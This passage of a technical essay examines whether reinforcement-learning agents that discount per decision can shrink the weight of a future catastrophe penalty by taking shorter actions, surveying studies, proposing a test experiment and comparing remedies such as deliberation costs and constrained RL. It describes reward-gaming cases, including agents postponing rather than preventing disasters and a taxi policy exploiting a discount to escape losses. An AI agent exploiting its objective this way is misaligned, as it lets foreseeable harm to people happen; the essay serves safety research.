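This isn't good evidence against the shortening incentive, because SEAC also deducts 1 point for every decision. For a penalty of 100 and a γ of 0.99, the break-even deduction C(1−γ) is exactly 1 point. Extra decisions before a crash therefore left the agent slightly worse off, because it also lost points at each decision for its distance from the goal. Wang and Beltrame introduced the deduction to save computing power and didn't test other penalties or discounting rules.

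A later version of the algorithm could even favour longer actions before a crash. *Variable Time Step Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* (Wang and Beltrame, 2024) still applies γ once per decision, but multiplies the task reward by the shortest allowed duration divided by the chosen one. This favours short actions when the reward is positive, but a 100-point penalty during an action ten times the minimum length counts as only 10 points before any other scaling.

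*Reinforcement Learning with Elastic Time Steps* (Wang and Beltrame, 2024) reports that the same algorithm made the fewest decisions of four methods in a racing game. The game doesn't detect crashes and the reward ignored collisions, so the agent had no crash penalty to discount. Wang and Beltrame also say that the rival method of Karimi and colleagues tended towards small discount factors and therefore planned less far ahead. But that method discounts by elapsed time, so any long action gets a small factor, whether or not the agent looks less far ahead in time.

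*TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) also discounts by elapsed time, so its agents are a useful comparison. One agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling. It could repeat a move up to seven times per decision. With one training schedule, it averaged 5.2 decisions per episode, compared with 27.9 for an ordinary agent. In a simulated moon landing, though, the agents quickly learned to make a new decision at nearly every step. Discounting gave them no incentive to shorten their actions, so short actions alone don't show that an agent has that incentive.

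Late in the cliff training, the number of decisions started to rise again. Biedenkapp and colleagues explain that the values of different durations had converged to the same number, so the program was breaking ties at random. The values should be equal when splitting an action doesn't change the return, as follows from the algebra. An agent can therefore drift towards making more decisions without gaining anything from them.

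Their pendulum task comes closest to showing an agent that changes the length of its actions in response to penalties. Early in training, long actions seemed to bring larger losses, so the agent mostly avoided them. It later learned when they were safe and roughly halved its number of decisions. The early avoidance probably came from the learning targets. The target for a long action contains several real losses, while the target for a short one contains a single loss plus an estimate of the rest, which may start near zero. Negative rewards can therefore make the agent favour short actions for a while, even when the discounting is correct.

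In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to play the fighting game Street Fighter II, where they lose points for taking damage. Agents that could choose how long their actions lasted kept choosing long ones, regardless of their remaining health or their distance from the opponent. The training used a standard algorithm with γ at 0.94, and the paper describes no adjustment for duration, so the discount presumably applied per decision. An agent close to defeat might therefore have been expected to shorten its actions.

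However, these agents usually won, and decision-step discounting favours long actions when a reward lies ahead. If victory is 8 seconds (480 frames) away, the bonus for winning keeps 40% of its weight when every action lasts 32 frames, but only 0.06% when every action lasts 4. Nguyen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that repeating one move can beat the scripted opponents and long actions make this easier to learn. Both explanations could be true. When the team fixed the durations instead, the win rate rose from 74% at 4 frames to 100% at 60, but the effective horizon also grew from about 1 second to 17.

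In *Adaptive Action Duration with Contextual Bandits for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Nallarasan and Ravindran, 2025), a separate module chooses how long each action lasts, up to 20 frames, in five Atari games. The main agent uses a standard learning rule, which normally applies γ once per decision. Actions of 1 to 5 frames were the most common in four of the games and made up 60% of actions in Space Invaders. These figures are rough, because the shares for three of the games add up to more than 100%. Verma and colleagues attribute the short actions in Space Invaders to the need for quick reflexes.

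The module could also favour short actions before a penalty for a separate reason. Its reward is the estimated value after an action minus the estimated value before it. Suppose a 100-point penalty lies 100 instances ahead and γ is 0.999 per instance, so the current value is −90.5. A one-instance action lowers the value by about 0.1, and a 20-instance action lowers it by 1.8. The module evaluates each action separately, so it prefers the short one without accounting for the twenty short actions needed to cover the same time. Discounting by elapsed time wouldn't remove this preference.

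| Agent | Discount | Penalty in the task | Durations learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAC | 0.99 per decision | 100 for a crash | Long at first, then short |
| SEAC's successor, racing | Per decision | None for crashes | Fewest decisions of four methods |
| TempoRL, cliff | Elapsed time | 1 for a fall | Mostly long |
| TempoRL, moon landing | Elapsed time | Not varied | Nearly all short |
| Fighting game | Apparently 0.94 per decision | Damage | Long, even at low health |
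| Atari module | Apparently per decision | Not varied | Short most common in four of five games |

None of these studies changed the size of a penalty, or the discounting rule, while keeping everything else the same.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn it writes a response made of tokens (small pieces of text) and may use a tool such as a search engine. It can therefore affect how many steps come before an outcome, whether steps are counted in turns or tokens.

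Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, found that agents took more steps when γ was higher. On Android app tasks, the average rose from 13.2 steps at γ = 0.5 to 22.7 at 0.9 and 44.8 at 1. The average rose similarly on desktop tasks. The paper also reports increases on two text-based tasks, but those numbers are less reliable because it gives conflicting averages for γ = 0.9, such as 22.5 and 58.5 steps for the same household task.

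In this case γ discounts a bonus for exploring. A learned score measures how useful the agent's notes are for completing the task. The bonus is the larger of the score for its current notes and γ² times the score after it has looked at something new. Hua and colleagues square γ because the agent needs one step to look and another to use what it found. At γ = 0.5, the new information has to more than quadruple the score before exploring increases the bonus. At 0.9 it has to raise the score by about 23%, and at 1 any improvement is enough.

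The agents took more steps at a high γ because exploring was more rewarding. This fits the pattern that discounting a positive reward discourages extra steps before it, but it doesn't show what an agent would do with a penalty ahead. The extra steps also gathered new information, whereas the incentive to shorten actions is about splitting the same behaviour into more pieces.

Other recent work compares counting steps by turns with counting them by tokens. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues that treating every token as a step makes values harder to estimate, because the agent's input grows one token at a time within a response, then by a whole block when a tool replies. *VAGEN* (2025) assigns credit to turns first and then to the tokens within them. *VETTA* (2026) gives turns and tokens separate discount factors and separate values of λ, the setting that controls how quickly credit fades.

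Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, set γ to 1 and reward only the final result. They prove that the return is then the same whether steps are counted as turns or tokens, so an agent can't gain from discounting by adding either. They still reduce credit over time, multiplying it by 0.80 per turn and, separately, by 0.95 per token within a turn. On a search benchmark, a small model that received credit only by turn answered 41.8% of questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for a standard token-by-token method and 48.1% for the full method, which uses both kinds of credit. The 0.9-point difference between turn-only credit and the standard method is weak evidence for counting by turns, because each setting they varied had only one training run and the full method also updates the policy differently from the standard one.

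All four methods count turns or tokens, not seconds. A tool call belongs to a single turn whether it takes a second or an hour, and the token count in *VETTA* leaves out the tool's output. If γ were below 1 on either count, an agent could reduce the discounted weight of a penalty due at a fixed time by taking more turns or writing more before it. However, the researchers tested these methods on completing tasks, not on delaying penalties.

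### An experiment that could settle it

A small simulation could test whether an agent can learn the exploit. In the simplest version, a penalty of 100 points arrives at instance 100, and the agent chooses only how long each "keep going" action lasts, from 1 to 20 instances. Nothing else happens before the penalty, so shorter actions can't improve the agent's control. The agent should observe how much time is left, and the designer should leave out entropy bonuses and per-decision penalties, since both can affect durations.

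The two discounting rules need to have the same horizon at some reference action duration. When actions last 20 instances, a discount factor of 0.97 per decision matches one of about 0.9985 per instance, giving both rules a horizon of roughly 660 instances. The horizons match only while actions keep that length.

The agent would first face a penalty it cannot prevent. Under decision-step discounting it should learn one-instance actions, and under time-based discounting it should have no preference. The experimenter would then replace the penalty with a reward of 100 points. The decision-step agent should switch to 20-instance actions, while the time-based agent should still have no preference. This reversal would be hard to explain by anything except the discount. A run with neither penalty nor reward would show how action durations drift when every choice is equally good, as they did in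 the cliff task.

Next, the agent gets the chance to prevent the penalty by giving up 20 points at the start. Four versions would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of a short horizon:

| Discount and durations | Points the penalty takes off the return | Expected to prevent it? | Gains from shortening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 per decision, always 20 instances | 85.9 | Yes | Has no choice |
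| 0.97 per decision, 1 to 20 instances | As little as 4.8 | No | Yes |
| 0.9985 per instance, 1 to 20 instances | About 86 | Yes | No |
| 0.97 per instance, 1 to 20 instances | 4.8 | No | No |

Because the last agent would also let the catastrophe happen, the experimenter has to measure durations as well as how often the agent prevents the penalty. They should measure total damage without discounting, so that results are comparable across versions.

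The order of training matters too. An agent that starts with random durations makes about ten decisions before the penalty, which then counts as roughly 74 points. It would probably learn to give up 20 points to prevent the penalty before it discovered how much short actions help, so the exploit would not appear in the experiment. Training the agent without the option to prevent the penalty and adding that option later would avoid this. The task is also small enough to solve exactly, which would show whether an agent that keeps using long actions has failed to find the best policy.

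If the small agent learns the exploit, the next step is to test a full layered controller such as HiTS. An experimenter could add a timed penalty to Drawbridge, raise the five-subgoal limit and remove the penalty for each subgoal. If HiTS still kept its actions long under decision-step discounting, the exploit might be too hard for such a controller to learn, even though it would raise the return.

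## When is discounting by decisions the better choice?

Time-based discounting has a drawback for agents that plan with long actions, called options. If γ is 0.99 per instance, an option that lasts 100 instances multiplies the weight of everything after it by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Ten such options in a row reduce the weight to about 0.00004, so although the agent can plan 1,000 instances ahead in ten decisions, the end of that plan hardly affects its choices. In *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) argue that long options should let an agent look further ahead as well as act for longer.

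Suppose one goal pays 1 point and a more distant one pays 2. With γ = 0.95 per instance, the agent prefers the larger reward only if reaching it takes at most 13 extra instances. On a map of the same shape with every distance doubled, the agent may switch to the smaller reward, even though it still faces a single choice between two options. Maximising the average reward per instance wouldn't help because, as Harutyunyan and colleagues point out, every policy has a long-run average of zero if the agent stays at its goal forever and earns nothing more.

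### Separate discounts for time and decisions

Their proposal replaces the single γ with three discount factors:

- γ_r discounts rewards inside an option by the time since the option began.
- γ_p discounts whatever follows an option by the option's duration.
- γ_d applies once per decision, however long the option lasts, and can depend on the state where the option ends.

After an option of duration d, the learning target becomes R + γ_d γ_p^d V(s′), where R uses γ_r. An agent that plans with a model of its options needs the same discount averaged over the possible durations:

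P(s′|s) = γ_d × E[γ_p^d if the option ends in s′, and 0 otherwise].

This is the probability that an option started in s ends in s′, with each possible duration weighted by its discount. Setting γ_p = γ_r and γ_d = 1 gives ordinary time-based discounting. Setting γ_p = 1 and γ_d below 1 gives decision-step discounting between options, while rewards inside an option are still discounted by time. A later reward can then count for more than an earlier one. With γ_r = 0.9, γ_p = 1 and γ_d = 0.97, a reward at the last instance of a ten-instance option has a weight of 0.39, but one at the first instance of the next option has a weight of 0.97.

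Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the values still converge if options have a maximum length and the agent can reach some discount below 1. They also show that their scheme is equivalent to discounting at every instance by

γ_p (1 − β(1 − γ_d)),

with adjusted rewards and stopping rules, where β is the probability that the option stops in the state it has just reached. With γ_p = 1 and γ_d = 0.97, this factor is 1 while an option continues and 0.97 when it ends. An agent that controls when its options end therefore controls its own discount.

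### Less variance, more bias

Random durations make time-based targets noisy. In the earlier example of an action that lasts either 1 instance or 199, the discount is either 0.990 or 0.135. An agent that has seen the action only twice may have a very poor estimate of the average, 0.563. If γ_p is 1, both durations give the same discount, so this source of noise disappears.

Harutyunyan and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error in the agent's values. For a given number of samples per option, it is proportional to

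[(γ_p^m − γ_p^M) w + γ_p^m v] / (1 − γ_d γ_p^m),

where m and M are the shortest and longest durations, w reflects how much the states where options end are worth, and v is the largest difference in value between states where the same option might end. If options last 1 to 10 instances, the difference in the first bracket is 0.55 at γ_p = 0.9, 0.09 at 0.99 and zero at 1. A discount factor closer to 1 usually increases variance, but here it can reduce it.

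The benefit depends on v being small, as it is for an option that reliably leads to one doorway. If an option might end in either safety or a wreck, v is large, and the term containing v grows with γ_p. The denominator also shrinks as γ_p approaches 1, so γ_d must stay below 1 to keep the limit finite.

Discounting by decisions introduces bias, meaning that its values differ from those that time-based discounting would give. The upper bound on this bias grows with the gap between γ_p and γ_r and with the gap between γ_d and 1. It is also proportional to the largest reward or penalty in the task, so adding a rare penalty of 10,000 points to a task with ordinary rewards of 1 point makes the bound 10,000 times larger.

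The two sources of bias can partly cancel, since a high γ_p discounts too little and a γ_d below 1 discounts more. They cancel exactly if, for each pair of starting and ending states, γ_d equals the average time-based discount divided by the average discount under γ_p. For the action that lasts 1 or 199 instances, γ_d is 0.563 when γ_p is 1. The program then applies the correct average every time instead of a noisy sample, and splitting an action of known length no longer changes the weight of what follows. But the program has to learn that average for every option, and Harutyunyan and colleagues think it probably can't be obtained exactly.

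In *The Expected-Length Model of Options*, Abel, Winder and colleagues handle random durations by discounting by γ to the power of the average duration. As the earlier example showed, this gives too little weight to a penalty that comes after the action. But the agent needs to learn only an average length and the probability of each ending state, not a probability for every combination of duration and ending state. Abel and colleagues prove a limit on the error for tasks in which the agent tries to reach a goal, and the error is smallest when durations vary little. Because duration stays in the exponent, an agent can't shrink a penalty by splitting an action of known length.

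### Three experiments

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the variance result on the four-room grid described earlier. The agent started in the top-left room and earned 10 points at the goal. Its options led to the doorways but took a random action half the time, so their durations varied widely. The program used a limited number of sampled runs to estimate where and when each option would end, then planned with those estimates. Over 100 repetitions, the plans lost the most value at low γ_p, where bias dominated. At higher values, the loss followed the shape of the variance limit and fell as γ_p approached 1. The pattern faded when the program had more samples, since there was less variance to remove.

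The next experiment varied the size of the grid. One goal gave 1 point and the other gave 2, options took a random action 5% of the time, and the program had only two samples of each option. An agent with γ_p below 1 and γ_d = 1 did worse as the grid grew, while an agent with γ_p = 1 and γ_d below 1 did equally well at every size. Harutyunyan and colleagues scored both agents with a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻⁸, which barely discounts. This comparison favours decision-step discounting because the time-based agent kept the same γ_p while its journeys got longer. At γ = 0.999 per instance, an agent would accept up to 692 extra instances to get 2 points instead of 1, compared with 13 at γ = 0.95. A designer who knows the size of the grid could therefore raise γ, though learning would take longer.

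In the last experiment, the agent learned by trial and error on a chain of states. It could take one large reward on the left or collect a series of smaller rewards that added up to more. Each of its two options moved it in one direction until it reached a reward. The number of steps between rewards varied, and the agent had a small chance of dying, which ended the episode early. When γ_p was higher than γ_r, the agent quickly learned to collect the series, even when γ_r was very low. When the rewards were noisy and the agent sometimes failed to move, a high γ_p with an intermediate γ_r worked best. The reported runs used γ_d = 1, and other values gave qualitatively similar results. These results therefore support weakening the discount for duration rather than adding one for each decision.

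All three tasks had ready-made options and only positive goal rewards. The experiments show that weaker discounting for duration can help such agents plan, but they couldn't have revealed an incentive to shorten options, because no agent had a penalty to push further away.

### A catastrophe a hundred instances ahead

Suppose a penalty of 100 points arrives 100 instances ahead, just after an option ends. Its weight is γ_d^k γ_p¹⁰⁰, where k is the number of options before it. The table shows how many points the penalty takes off the return.

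| Duration discount γ_p | Decision discount γ_d | 5 options of 20 | 100 options of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 85.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 77.7 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 99.5 | 90.5 |

Harutyunyan and colleagues' proposal works well if the agent must use 20-instance options. With γ_p = 1 and γ_d = 0.97, the agent would give up 20 points to prevent the catastrophe, while a time-based agent with a discount factor of 0.97 per instance would not. But if the agent can choose one-instance options, the discounted penalty falls to 4.8 points and the shortening incentive returns in full.

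Mixing the two rules doesn't remove the incentive, because each extra decision still multiplies the penalty by γ_d. With γ_p = 0.999 and γ_d = 0.97, the agent can reduce the penalty from 77.7 points to 4.3.

A γ_d very close to 1 makes the incentive to split options much weaker. At 0.999, the agent gains at most about 9 points by splitting its five options into a hundred, and it would still give up 20 points to prevent the penalty. The designer can check this in advance by assuming that every action lasts one instance, which gives the smallest weight the penalty could have. But a γ_d of 0.999 also slows learning. By the bound of Chen and colleagues, learning could take about thirty times as many rounds of updates as it would at 0.97.

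### When the two positions agree

Bortkiewicz and colleagues object to decision-step discounting when the policy has "any control over the duration of actions". Harutyunyan and colleagues assume a fixed policy for choosing options, so the agent in their analysis can't adjust the number of decisions to make a penalty count for less. The two papers don't contradict each other, since Harutyunyan and colleagues show how to estimate a given policy's value more accurately, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues warn about what an agent may do when it optimises that value.

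Decision-step discounting is safe from the exploit if the agent can't change how many decisions come before the catastrophe. This holds when a controller decides at fixed intervals, or when outside events trigger each decision. In *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, passenger calls triggered the decisions, and a fixed discount per decision worked best.

A fixed set of options doesn't guarantee this. If the set includes both "wait 20 instances" and "wait 1 instance", the agent can shrink the penalty by repeatedly choosing the short wait. In the four-room grid, an agent could similarly walk back and forth between two nearby doorways. The designer therefore has to check how much the number of decisions can vary. If every option lasts between 10 and 25 instances, the agent makes 4 to 10 decisions in 100 instances, and a penalty of 100 points counts as 73.7 to 88.5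 points at γ_d = 0.97. That range is narrow enough that the agent always gives up 20 points for prevention.

The designer could also make γ_d depend on the state. On the ship's voyage, γ_d could be 0.97 at a few buoys along the river and 1 everywhere else. Extra decisions between buoys would then not change the weight of a collision. For this to work fully, the discount would have to apply whenever the ship passes a buoy, even if no option ends there. Otherwise the agent could still change the discount by choosing where to end its options.

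### Charging for each decision

A designer who wants to keep decision-step discounting could penalize the agent for each decision, as HiTS does for each subgoal. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) developed such a penalty, called a deliberation cost, for a different purpose. They reasoned that choosing an option takes more computation than following one that is already running, so good options should let an agent make decisions less often.

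Their work builds on option-critic, an algorithm that learns both what each option does and when it stops. Option-critic compares the value of continuing the current option, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing again, V(s). If continuing is worth less, it raises the probability of stopping in that state. Harb and colleagues subtract a cost η when an option ends, so the comparison uses

Q(s, o) − V(s) + η.

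The agent then learns to stop an option only if choosing again is better by more than η. Longer options spread η over more instances. If an option continues with probability 0.95 at each instance and γ is 0.99, this comes to about 0.06η per instance, compared with η for an option that always stops after one.

The cost improved results in most of the settings Harb and colleagues tested on four Atari games, but the effect varied. With a cost of η = 0.02 and a version of the method that considers only the immediate cost, the score rose from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. In the version that also considers later costs, η = 0.005 reduced the Hero score to zero. Harb and colleagues explain that the effect of η depends on its size relative to the state values, so games with many high rewards need a larger cost. Klissarov and colleagues list how to choose this cost as an open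 problem in their overview.

### Why learned options shrink anyway

Harb and colleagues needed the cost because options learned without one soon stopped at every step. The shortening incentive can't explain this, since option-critic discounts at every time step. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks (2017)* explains the general reason, which is that single-step actions are enough to behave optimally, so an agent that maximises its return doesn't need long options.

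Liu and Jing (2026) explain in *When Do Options Help?* why options shrink towards single steps. If V(s) is the value of the best available option, continuing the current option can never be worth more than V(s). The value of continuing minus V(s) is therefore zero or negative, so the update can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. If the program mistakenly values another option 0.1 points higher for a while, it makes the current option more likely to stop. Correcting the mistake returns the difference to zero, which leaves the probability of stopping at its raised level. Adding η to the difference makes it positive when the options are nearly equal, which lets the program lengthen them again.

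Short options can perform nearly as well as longer ones. Liu and Jing tested an agent in a four-room grid where it lost 1 point per step. With eight options, it reached the goal in an average of 122.5 steps when every option had to stop after one step, and 117.4 when it learned when to stop them. With one option, both versions needed about 963 steps. The benefit of having more options therefore didn't come from their length.

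Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, measured how different costs affected the length of options and the length of the agent's route, again in four rooms:

| Cost of ending an option | Average option length | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 1.73 | 33.0 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 |
| Falls as the option gets longer | 27.28 | 68.7 |
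| Depends on the value of switching | 2.99 | 19.1 |

The longest options coincided with the longest routes, so a designer shouldn't treat long options as a goal in themselves. The last row shows the method that Ammoura and colleagues propose, which sets the cost to the difference in value between the current option and the best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is at least as good. In a separate task with a rolling ball, this agent succeeded in 52% of its first ten attempts after the goal moved, compared with 18% for a fixed cost. The results varied widely between training runs.

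This adaptive cost would not prevent the exploit under decision-step discounting. When a penalty lies ahead, a short option can have a higher value than a long one only because it leads to more decisions before the penalty. The cost of leaving the long option is then zero when it should be positive.

Learned options tend to shrink, which also creates a new problem for decision-step discounting. If they shrink from 20 instances to one, the discounted value of a penalty 100 instances ahead falls from 85.9 points to 4.8, even if the shrinking has nothing to do with the penalty. Under time-based discounting, the penalty's weight would stay the same.

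### How large the charge has to be

As shown earlier, if a penalty of size C ends the episode, an agent stops gaining from extra decisions before it once the charge c reaches C(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, this threshold is 3 points for a penalty of 100 and 300 for a penalty of 10,000. If k decisions come before the penalty, adding one more reduces the discounted penalty by Cγ^k(1 − γ) and adds a discounted charge of cγ^k. The factor γ^k cancels, so the threshold doesn't depend on how far away the penalty is.

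A charge of 300 would far outweigh the ordinary rewards in a task like Drawbridge, where the ship loses 1 point per instance. The agent would stick to an outdated plan unless a new one saved it more than 300 instances. In the randomised version, if a ship had planned for an opening at instance 600 and the bridge opened at 400, it would waste 200 instances rather than incur the charge for a new decision.

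Such a charge can also remove the reason to prevent the catastrophe. If the process would otherwise continue forever with no other rewards, the charges for all future decisions add up to c/(1 − γ). When c equals C(1 − γ), that sum is C, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the catastrophe. With a larger charge, it would do better to let the catastrophe end the episode at once. The problem is smaller in a short task. With a penalty of 100, a charge of 3 and 100 instances to fill, an agent that loses 20 points on prevention and then takes five long actions loses about 34 points in total. This is less than the penalty, so the agent still prevents the catastrophe.

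A fixed charge also can't suit every state. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, a penalty of 10,000 has an expected size of 100, and a charge of 3 is enough. Once the catastrophe is certain, the agent needs a charge of 300.

The designer could try to match the charge to each state. If the future from some moment on is worth V, an extra decision at that moment changes its contribution from V to γV − c. These are equal when c = −(1 − γ)V, which is a charge of 3 points for a future worth −100 points and a bonus of 3 points for a future worth +100. Applying this charge at every decision cancels the decision discount, so it would be simpler to set γ_d to 1 and discount by elapsed time.

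With time-based discounting, extra decisions don't change the penalty's weight, so a per-decision charge doesn't have to grow with the penalty. It only has to give the agent a small reason to prefer long actions. At γ = 0.999 per instance and 0.05 points per decision, the charges over 100 instances total about 4.8 points with one-instance actions and about 0.2 with 20-instance actions.

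## Does discounting by elapsed time make distant catastrophes count?

Discounting by elapsed time stops an agent from shrinking a penalty by making more decisions, but the penalty still counts for less the further away it is. At γ = 0.999 per instance, a penalty of 100 points counts as 90.5 points if it is 100 instances away, 36.8 points at 1,000 instances, and about 0.0045 points at 10,000. An agent that could prevent the event by giving up 20 points now would do so only if the event were at most 1,608 instances away. For the agent to make the same choice at 10,000 instances, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 443,000 points.

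A penalty 10,000 instances away may not be far away in real time. In the tennis task, where each instance lasts 10 milliseconds, it is 100 seconds away. The designer could keep 90% of the penalty's weight by raising γ to 0.99999, but with one-instance actions, learning could then take about a hundred times as many rounds of updates.

### Real delay and delay on the decision clock

Under time-based discounting, an agent still gains by delaying a catastrophe. Moving the event from 100 to 1,100 instances away reduces the discounted value of a 100-point penalty from 90.5 to 33.3 points. Under decision-step discounting, the agent could get a similar reduction just by shortening its decision steps, with the event still at instance 100.

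A real delay can be useful because it may give people time to find a repair or move out of the way. Giving a distant catastrophe little weight can also be correct, according to the survival argument for discounting. If the process has a 0.1% chance of ending harmlessly at every instance, a catastrophe due in 10,000 instances will almost certainly not occur, and 0.999 is the correct discount factor. But if the designer chose 0.999 only to make training stable, and the process won't end early, the catastrophe will occur and the small weight is a mistake.

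An agent may also postpone a disaster that it should prevent. Suppose a 100-point penalty lies 100 instances ahead, and the agent can either lose 20 points to prevent it or lose 5 points to postpone it by 2,000 instances. If the agent postpones, it loses 5 points now and 12.2 discounted points later. The total of 17.2 is less than 20, so it postpones. If it gets no second chance to prevent the event, the undiscounted loss is 105 points instead of 20.

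### How large the penalty must be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) work out how large a penalty has to be for the best policy to avoid failure. They assume that once a failure becomes unavoidable, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, it happens within H steps. After failing, the agent stays in the failed state forever and loses C points at every step.

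An unsafe action can at best earn the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before the losses begin. A safe action can at worst lead to the lowest reward, r_min, forever. The safe action is always better if

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ) < r_min/(1 − γ),

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The table gives this minimum for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Steps before failure, H | Minimum C at γ = 0.99 | Minimum C at γ = 0.999 |
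|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 151 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | About 4 × 10⁴³ | About 22,000 |

Since the agent loses C at every step, one failure carries a total penalty of C/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the minimums for 10 and 500 steps are equivalent to single penalties of about 11 and 15,100 points.

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots, with γ at 0.99 and a learned model that predicted 10 steps ahead. The method led to fewer failures than several others and earned competitive rewards. The failures were falls and, for one robot, its head touching the ground. A short horizon suits such accidents, but the same penalty could be far too small for a failure that takes hundreds of steps to happen.

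With decision-step discounting, H counts decisions, so the agent can raise it by taking shorter actions. Suppose the ship can no longer stop once it is 100 instances from the bridge, rewards per decision lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.97 per decision. With 20-instance actions, H is 5 and C must exceed 0.16. With one-instance actions, H is 100 and C must exceed 20. A C calculated for the long actions could therefore be more than a hundred times too small for the short ones. With time-based discounting, H is 100 instances however long each action is.

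The bound also assumes that each action's outcome is certain. When outcomes are random, a penalty large enough for distant failures can make the agent far too cautious about near ones. With γ = 0.99 and C = 151, a 1% chance of immediate failure reduces the expected return by 151 points, more than the 100 points the agent could earn from perfect rewards forever. A 1% chance of failing 500 steps later reduces it by only about 1 point. Raising C scales both reductions by the same factor, so it can't correct the imbalance.

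Even a penalty that is large enough in theory may not prevent every catastrophe in practice. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the Atari games Pong and Road Runner with a penalty larger than the maximum total discounted reward an agent could earn in an episode. The agents could avoid these catastrophes at the last moment, so discounting hardly reduced the penalty. Still, the catastrophe rate didn't appear to fall to zero. In Pong, catastrophes continued because the network forgot how bad they were once they became rare, and the agent had to cause more of them to relearn it.

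### Limiting the chance of a catastrophe

A designer can instead take catastrophes out of the reward and limit how often they may happen. In this approach, called constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate safety measure, such as the number of catastrophes, within a set limit.

The limit doesn't help with distant events if the cost is discounted too, and many methods still discount it. *CSPO* (2026) discounts safety costs at every step, and so does *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which gives them their own discount factor. If that factor is 0.999, the limit is 0.01 and a catastrophe has a cost of 1, a policy that is certain to cause a catastrophe still meets the limit when the catastrophe is at least 4,603 steps away.

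*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) applies the survival argument, which treats γ as the probability that an imagined episode continues after each step, to discounted safety values. A policy's safety value is then the probability that no violation happens before the episode randomly ends. At γ = 0.999, a policy that always fails at step 10,000 would score 0.99995 out of 1, because the imagined episode almost always ends before that step.

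An undiscounted limit applies to the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce such a limit by giving the agent a risk allowance:

1. The program calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from each state, with a small margin for error.
2. The agent starts with an allowance, such as 1%, which becomes part of the state it observes.
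3. With each action, the agent also chooses an allowance for every state that might come next. Their average, weighted by probability, can't exceed the current allowance, and none can be lower than the risk calculated for that state.

A ship that has a 1% allowance and is equally likely to enter calm water or rapids could assign 0% to the calm water and 2% to the rapids. The limit holds during and after training. The allowance doesn't depend on time or the number of decisions, so an agent couldn't weaken the limit by shortening its actions, provided the program also checks for catastrophes inside long actions.

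The main drawback is that the designer must know in advance how actions affect safety. The agent also needs the allowance as an extra input. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that when rewards are discounted and the safety cost isn't, there may be no best policy that depends only on the current state.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) instead limit the probability of failure within a fixed period. Failures count equally during that period and not at all after it. They used their method, which doesn't need a known model, to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. The method's guarantee allows for errors in the estimated risk, but they acknowledge that the version used on the robots didn't meet all of the guarantee's assumptions.

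### Leaving some of the time undiscounted

A designer can also keep catastrophes in the reward and change where the discount applies. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) lets the discount factor γ depend on the current state, the action and the next state. If γ were 1 from the point where a disaster becomes unavoidable until it happens, the penalty would keep its full weight at that point, even if the disaster were 10,000 time steps away.

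This requires the designer to know where that point is, and it also keeps ordinary rewards on the doomed stretch at full weight. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per instance everywhere and γ is 0.999 on safe stretches. A safe future is then worth 1,000 points, while the doomed stretch is worth 10,000 points minus the penalty, so with a penalty of 100 the agent would choose disaster. To prevent this, the designer would have to leave only the penalty undiscounted, or make it larger than 9,000 points.

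In White's taxi example, a badly placed discount lets the agent escape losses. The taxi loses about 1 point per step until it has picked up and delivered a passenger. In one version, γ is zero whenever the taxi is at the pickup platform with the passenger aboard. The best policy is then to pick up the passenger and repeatedly drive off the platform and back. Each return removes all future losses from the total, so the taxi never makes the delivery. This policy was computed, and it exploited a discount tied to a place, not to the number of decisions. Still, it shows that the return-maximising policy can steer an agent to places where the discount removes later losses. White avoids the problem by applying the discount only to the act of picking up the passenger.

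*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) discounts the future more after a safety violation. Its method multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by a number α between 0 and 1, which is smaller for worse violations. If α is 0.5 and the future is worth 200 points, a violation loses the agent 100 points. But if the future is worth −200 points, a violation raises that to −100, so the agent gains from it. Milosevic and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards are never negative, but the method would backfire in Drawbridge, where the agent loses a point per instance. Their safety limit also averages survival over a random horizon, so it still gives distant failures little weight.

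Eventual discounting removes the effect of delay altogether. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) develops it for tasks in which an agent must keep returning to a good state forever. The method applies γ only when the agent is in a good state and uses a factor of 1 otherwise.

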